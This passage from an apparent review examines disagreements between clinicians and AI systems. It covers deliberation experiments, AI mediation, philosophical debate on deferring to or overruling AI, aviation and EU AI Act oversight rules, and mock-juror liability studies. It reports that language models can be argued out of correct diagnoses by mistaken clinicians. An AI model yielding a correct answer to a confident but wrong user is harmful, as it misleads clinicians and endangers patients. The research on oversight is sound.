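new AI view = [(1 − *U*) × AI's view + *S* × person's view] / (1 − *U* + *S*)

*U* is the AI's uncertainty and *S* is a score for the strength of the person's argument. Suppose the AI thinks an applicant's grades add ten percentage points to the chance of admission, while the person thinks they subtract five. If *U* is 0.2 and *S* is 0.4, the AI revises its estimate to plus five. An argument that only sounds strong could move the AI just as far.

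People who deliberated were right 59.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who saw explained advice, but they were not significantly more accurate than people working alone. They did better than the explained-advice group because they followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions (47%, compared with 65%). The two groups rejected correct predictions about as often (32% with deliberation and 29% with explained advice).

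However, the AI was right in only half of the cases, so resisting it helped more than it usually would. If those four rates stayed the same, deliberation would lose its advantage once the AI was right more than about 86% of the time. Each person also judged only four applicants.

Deliberation can also mislead the AI. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes simulated conversations in which a clinician defends a diagnosis to a language model, including cases where the model was right at first and the clinician was wrong. The clinician's input can move the model toward a correct answer or a harmful one, which is another reason to record the AI's answer before giving it the clinician's.

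### An AI devil's advocate in a group

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 138 groups of three chose the best of several job candidates in an online chat. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so a group could reliably identify the best candidate only by sharing it. In some groups, a language model summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate by arguing against the view the group was about to adopt. The model did not know which candidate was best.

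The share of groups that reached consensus on the right candidate rose from 32.6% without the model to 56.5% with it, so accuracy improved as well as agreement. But the experiment did not test the three interventions separately, so the summaries or the prompts to quiet members may account for most of the improvement. The task also suited the model, because the groups' main problem was unshared information. Experts who all have the same scan and disagree about what it shows might gain less.

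Most of the evidence on devil's advocates used alone is about how people feel. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said that working with one made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Others saw little effect on the decision, and one doubted that it was worth the mental effort. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version that also lets a dissenter send arguments privately to the AI, which presents them without revealing their source. This could protect a junior doctor who disagrees with a consultant, although colleagues might give an argument less weight if they think a machine came up with it.

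### AI mediation of group statements

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024, looks for a statement that a divided group can endorse. Participants write down their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts possible group statements, and another predicts how much each participant would endorse them. Participants then criticise the leading statement, and the system revises it.

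In a large British study, participants rated the AI mediator's statements more highly than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the AI's statements, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided after the mediation. The study measured agreement and satisfaction but could not measure accuracy, because the questions had no reference answers.

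The system first gave majority and minority opinions weight in proportion to their size, then gave minorities more than their share after the criticisms. The extra weight may be welcome in a political discussion, but it would not make the minority more likely to be right in a factual dispute.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine does not give participants any new information. If doctors disagree about whether a shadow is a tumour, the machine could help them write a statement they all accept without establishing whether it is one. A mediator for that dispute would need to identify what the doctors disagree about and which test could settle it.

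## Who has the final say and who answers for it

A doctor and an AI system may still disagree after discussing a case, but the patient needs treatment. The hospital therefore needs a rule about whose answer prevails, and a court may later consider who is responsible for the result. Philosophers have debated a simpler version of the first problem, which is how far people should change their minds when an equal disagrees with them.

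### Disagreement between equals

In an example from the philosopher David Christensen (2007), two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other calculates $45. On the conciliatory view, both should become less confident. The strictest version is the equal-weight view, on which neither friend may favour an answer merely because it is her own, so each should consider the two answers equally likely until they check. On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned correctly from the evidence may keep her conclusion, because someone else's mistake doesn't weaken that evidence.

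Under the steadfast view, neither friend can tell whether she is permitted to stand by her answer, because the one who miscalculated may feel just as sure as the one who didn't. Philosophers disagree about the conciliatory view, so anyone who accepts it should lose confidence in it. It also needs a limit. If one friend instead says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, the other can reasonably conclude that her friend has made a mistake this time.

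For yes-or-no questions, track records support much the same conclusion as the equal-weight view. If two doctors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 32 of 100 cases, and each will be right in 16. The doctor in the earlier override example was also right 80% of the time, but the AI system was right 90% of the time, so she was right in only 8 of their 26 disputes. That share is a starting point for confidence in her answer, and strong evidence in the particular case, such as a temperature that the system has plainly misread, can justify much more.

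### Can an AI system be an equal?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers when they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, argue that AI diagnostic systems do not qualify. Doctors base their opinions on reasons that colleagues can challenge, and they can settle disputes by discussing those reasons. The systems Kempt and Nagel have in mind find patterns in data, and a doctor's arguments won't change their output. Some techniques estimate which features influenced an output, but the doctor still has to supply the medical reasoning.

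Today's language models weaken this argument, because they give reasons and respond to objections. In the diagnosis trial described earlier, the system withdrew its claim about a fever when a doctor challenged it. But the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its answer, and a mistaken clinician can talk it out of a correct diagnosis. Exchanging reasons with a model is therefore less informative than doing so with a good colleague.

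Kempt and Nagel also imagine a colleague with an excellent record who disagrees with a doctor's diagnosis, gives a different one, and dies before anyone can discuss it. They think the doctor should not be allowed to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, since the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it. This seems too strict, because the colleague's opinion is still evidence, and a careful doctor might adopt it and answer for it herself. How far an AI's output should change her confidence depends on the AI's record and the evidence it used. However good that record is, responsibility has to rest with a person or an organisation.

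### Deferring to the AI

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, trace the case for deferring to AI systems back to two earlier papers. Grote and Berens (2020) imagine a dermatologist and an AI system that classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. They think deferring seems reasonable because the system probably learned from several experts' opinions, so disagreeing with it is more like disagreeing with a panel than with one colleague. Bjerring and Busch (2021) assume that the system is better than the doctor at reaching medical verdicts, and argue that she is therefore obliged to align her verdict with the system's.

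Neither paper recommends deference without reservations. Bjerring and Busch warn that it would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. According to Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, Grote and Berens worry that doctors will become reluctant to suggest rare diseases if an AI system can contradict them.

The best argument for deferring to an AI is that it has a good record. In four of the seven sets of medical decisions discussed earlier, doctors would have been right more often if they had always followed the AI. Where that is true, a hospital that encourages doctors to trust their own judgement is accepting avoidable errors.

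Pozzi and colleagues reply that claims about AI outperforming doctors are often inflated, and that accuracy in diagnosis does not make a system an authority on treatment. Doctors also have knowledge that is hard to quantify, from years of practice and from what patients tell them. Bjerring and Busch accept that such knowledge can excuse a doctor who departs from the AI's recommendation, but say she must justify doing so. This demand is fair only if the system has a strong record on similar patients. The comparison with a panel is also weak because experts can share a mistake, and a system that learned from their labels will repeat it.

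### Letting the clinician overrule the AI

Kempt and colleagues argue that the doctor should make the final decision because only she can take responsibility for it, while the software faces no consequences if the decision is wrong. They call her right to overrule the system, even mistakenly, a "prerogative to be wrong". But if the system's diagnosis is reasonable, she must have reasons for rejecting it, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's.

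They use three breast cancer patients to show which conflicts call for this prerogative. For the first, the doctor copies the treatment history incorrectly and the system gets it right. For the second, the system misreads the images and reports late-stage cancer. For the third, the doctor sees no cancer and the system reports an early stage, but she can understand how it reached that result. Only the third is what they call a meaningful disagreement. In the other two, whoever finds the error should correct it. A doctor may not know at first which situation she is in, so she has to look for an error before she uses her prerogative.

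Many guidelines give people the final say, including those of the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association (AMA). Patients may also prefer this. Pozzi and colleagues cite a questionnaire at a single hospital as evidence that patients accept AI more readily when a person can overrule it. This fits the earlier finding about bank customers. Neither result shows that the person improved the advice.

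Pozzi and colleagues object that such guidelines don't specify when overruling is appropriate. As a warning, they describe the 2015 accident on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at the British theme park Alton Towers. A person overruled a computerised safety system, and the resulting crash seriously injured five people. One accident shows that an override can be disastrous, but not how often overrides are mistaken. The counts of real overrides are better evidence of that, and they vary widely between tasks and between people.

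### Asking a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement". If an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the diagnosis of the doctor in charge, another doctor must give an opinion. If the diagnoses match, nobody needs to do anything more. The rule saves doctors' time on cases where the diagnoses match and sends disputed cases to someone who can discuss them.

Kempt and Nagel's rule resembles the hybrid confirmation tree, which was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets described earlier. But a tiebreaker in the tree judges the case without seeing the earlier answers, while Kempt and Nagel want the two doctors to exchange reasons. The accuracy results for the tree may therefore not apply to their rule.

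They also say that the rule avoids blaming a machine for a wrong diagnosis, because two doctors will have confirmed it. That is true only if the second doctor agrees with the first. If she agrees with the AI instead, the two doctors disagree, and if discussing the case doesn't resolve this, the hospital still needs to know which of them decides.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object to the assumption that no further check is needed when a doctor and an AI system agree. The two can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If the doctor has to justify rejecting the AI's answer, she should also have to justify treating a matching answer as confirmation. An opaque system makes both equally difficult. They argue that the rule, applied consistently, would require another doctor in every case. The AI would then save no time, which they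 consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

They are right that agreement needs some justification, but it needs less checking than disagreement does. In the override example, the doctor and the AI system agree on 74 of 100 cases, and about two of those answers are wrong. In the other 26, someone who always sided with the AI would be wrong eight times. Someone giving an extra opinion is therefore about 11 times as likely to encounter an error in a disputed case as in an agreed one.

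The difference shrinks when the errors are correlated. Pozzi and colleagues also cite research on "false confirmation", in which a mistaken AI strengthens a doctor's mistaken belief. Checking a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the AI agree, as suggested earlier for confirmation trees, would address both problems and cost much less than a second doctor for every patient.

### A patient with a small blood clot

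Pozzi and colleagues apply all three rules to an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

Clots of this kind can kill as many as 30% of patients if untreated, but the smallest ones may not always need treatment, especially in patients who bleed easily. Guidelines leave the choice to the doctor. A hypothetical AI system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. Dr Parker, an experienced clinician, prefers close monitoring without drugs. The patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding.

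| Rule | Result | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | Full-dose blood thinners | The system may have missed something Dr Parker learned from the patient |
| Let the clinician overrule | Monitoring without drugs | Dr Parker may dismiss a useful warning |
| Ask a second doctor | Another opinion before treatment | Treatment may come too late, or the second doctor may suggest a third option |

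Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr Parker might instead choose a short course of blood thinners, which takes account of PE-TER's recommendation without following it entirely. But a compromise needs its own medical justification, and this one could expose the patient to bleeding while giving less protection against clots. Dr Parker could also choose it if she had the final say, so the example is a reason not to reject the AI's advice outright whenever it differs from hers, but it isn't a reason to deny her the final say.

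They argue more broadly that people should work out what kind of disagreement they have before deciding how to handle it. Dr Parker and PE-TER may be using different evidence, weighing the same evidence differently, or prioritising different values. The case description doesn't make clear which applies. At one point, PE-TER can tailor its advice to patients with a high risk of bleeding, but at another, it compares this patient with others who are stable and generally healthy. Dr Parker can add the bleeding history and run PE-TER again if it was left out, but a second run will not help if PE-TER has already used it.

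The two could agree on every number and still disagree about treatment. Suppose both expect that, out of 100 such patients, four will have another dangerous clot without treatment and one with it, and that the drugs will raise the number of major bleeds from one to five. Treatment then prevents three clots and causes four bleeds. That is worthwhile if a clot is twice as bad as a bleed, but not if they are equally bad. Another scan wouldn't show how bad a clot is compared with a bleed, and the patient's fear of bleeding is directly relevant to that comparison.

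The claim is sound as advice about remedies. But identifying the type of disagreement takes time, and Pozzi and colleagues themselves reject a second opinion in this case partly because it would delay treatment. They also conclude that hospitals should not adopt one standard protocol for every disagreement. Even so, if the type is still unclear when treatment is due, someone has to make the decision. A hospital can ask doctors to look for missing evidence and conflicting priorities first, and also specify in advance who decides when time runs out.

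### Fixed rules in aviation

In some settings, there is no time to examine the disagreement. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends. The system is conventional software, not AI, but its instructions can contradict those of a human expert, the air traffic controller.

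On 1 July 2002, a controller told the crew of a Russian passenger jet over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend. Seconds later, the jet's collision-avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The crew of a cargo plane followed their own system's instruction to descend, and the two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

The international rules at the time did not make clear enough whether pilots should follow the system or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization later clarified that they should follow the system's instruction even when a controller says the opposite, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

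This rule makes sense because the system answers one narrow question from direct measurements, the pilots have only seconds to respond, and each crew's safety depends on the other crew obeying its instruction. If pilots decided case by case whom to believe, neither crew could rely on what the other would do. The rule does not require software to be generally wiser than controllers. Dr Parker's decision shares only some of the urgency, so the aviation rule is a poor model for it. The rule fits a medical device better if the device has to react within seconds to a single measurable danger.

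### Human review on appeal

An organisation can also let software decide and have a person review the decision only if someone complains. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for human intervention and contest the result when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means on the basis of a contract or their consent.

An appeals process is cheap to run, but it corrects only errors that somebody notices and has a reason to challenge. Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and makes 50 wrongful rejections and 50 wrongful approvals. Nobody appeals a wrongful approval. If a fifth of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal, and the reviewers get every appeal right, they will correct ten of the 100 errors. In cancer screening, a woman whom the software wrongly clears has no reason to appeal until she develops symptoms, so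 relying on appeals would miss the most serious mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems while the systems are in use. As Pozzi and colleagues note, these overseers must be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to stay alert to the danger of relying too much on the output. The article does not specify when they should override it.

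The article is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to recognise people at a distance. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

Requiring two reviewers to confirm a match protects people from false matches but misses some true ones. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches, but also only 81% of the true ones. If both make the same mistake because two faces look alike, the second review gives much less protection. It also doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because reviewers check only matches.

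These requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to other EU safety laws.

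### How jurors judge doctors who reject AI advice

A doctor's right to overrule an AI system is worth less if overruling it makes her more likely to lose a lawsuit. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments, published in *NEJM AI*, in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with more than 1,300 members of the public acting as mock jurors. The participants read about radiologists sued for malpractice, one after missing a brain bleed and the other after missing a lung cancer.

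The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. For the brain bleed, Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results:

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its "normal" results are wrong | About 33% |
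| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

In the lung cancer case, 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against a radiologist who had contradicted the AI. Bernstein thinks people often assume that AI gets everything right.

A correct flag is relevant to whether the radiologist took enough care, because it gave her a reason to look again. The strength of that reason depends on how often such flags are wrong. In the British screening study, arbiters overruled the AI on about 25 healthy women for every woman with cancer. A juror who heard only about the woman with cancer might consider it reckless to overrule the AI, although doing so spared the healthy women further tests. Jurors seldom hear about the many times when ignoring a flag was right, because people usually sue only after harm.

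Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did.

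The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so participants were responding to how careful the radiologist seemed. Recording an independent reading first may therefore protect doctors legally and make it easier to study their disagreements with AI, but it takes time that many radiologists lack. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether two readings would help when the AI misses the abnormality too, and that the study cannot predict real verdicts. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case.

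An earlier experiment suggests that doctors have less to fear from following AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had harmed a patient by accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation of standard or nonstandard care. The researchers concluded that potential jurors were surprisingly favourable to the use of AI, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*.

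If accepting a flag is legally safer than rejecting it, doctors have a reason to order tests they consider unnecessary. Bernstein warns of such "defensive medicine", which raises costs and makes patients anxious. Doctors might then hardly ever overrule the AI, even if their hospital formally gives them the final say.

### Who should answer for the AI's mistakes

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sell AI, the health systems that adopt it or the regulators, Bettelheim reports. Courts have set few precedents. In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who choose not to use an AI tool or who reject its recommendation. The policy would also make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective product harms a patient, according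 to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

British doctors have similar concerns. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a paper by Medical Protection, an organisation that supports doctors in legal disputes. Medical Protection warns that doctors could face negligence claims for rejecting good AI advice or for following bad advice.

The law in England and Wales adds to the problem. A patient harmed by a defective product can claim against its manufacturer without proving negligence, but courts have held that software by itself is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. The patient then has to show that somebody was negligent, and the doctor is the most obvious person to sue. The position is not fully settled, and the Law Commission plans to review it. Phillips also notes that negligence law has the advantage of letting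 a court consider who owed the patient a duty of care and what standard applied in the particular case.

The AMA and Medical Protection both represent doctors, so their proposals favour doctors. Complete protection for anyone who rejects AI advice would remove the pressure to order needless tests, but it would also protect a doctor who ignored a good warning without looking at it. The many unjustified responses to red warnings in the Kenyan trial suggest this is a realistic concern.

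Kempt and colleagues require doctors to have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis, which suggests a narrower rule. A doctor would be protected if she had considered the AI's output and recorded a reason for rejecting it that was reasonable given what she knew at the time. They also separate responsibility from blame. A doctor who properly consulted a system and agreed with its wrong diagnosis is still responsible for the decision, but she may deserve less blame than one who never consulted it.

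Either rule would work better if the law required developers to disclose how their systems perform, as the AMA also wants. Doctors need the error rates to decide whether to override a flag, and jurors need them to judge whether that decision was reasonable.
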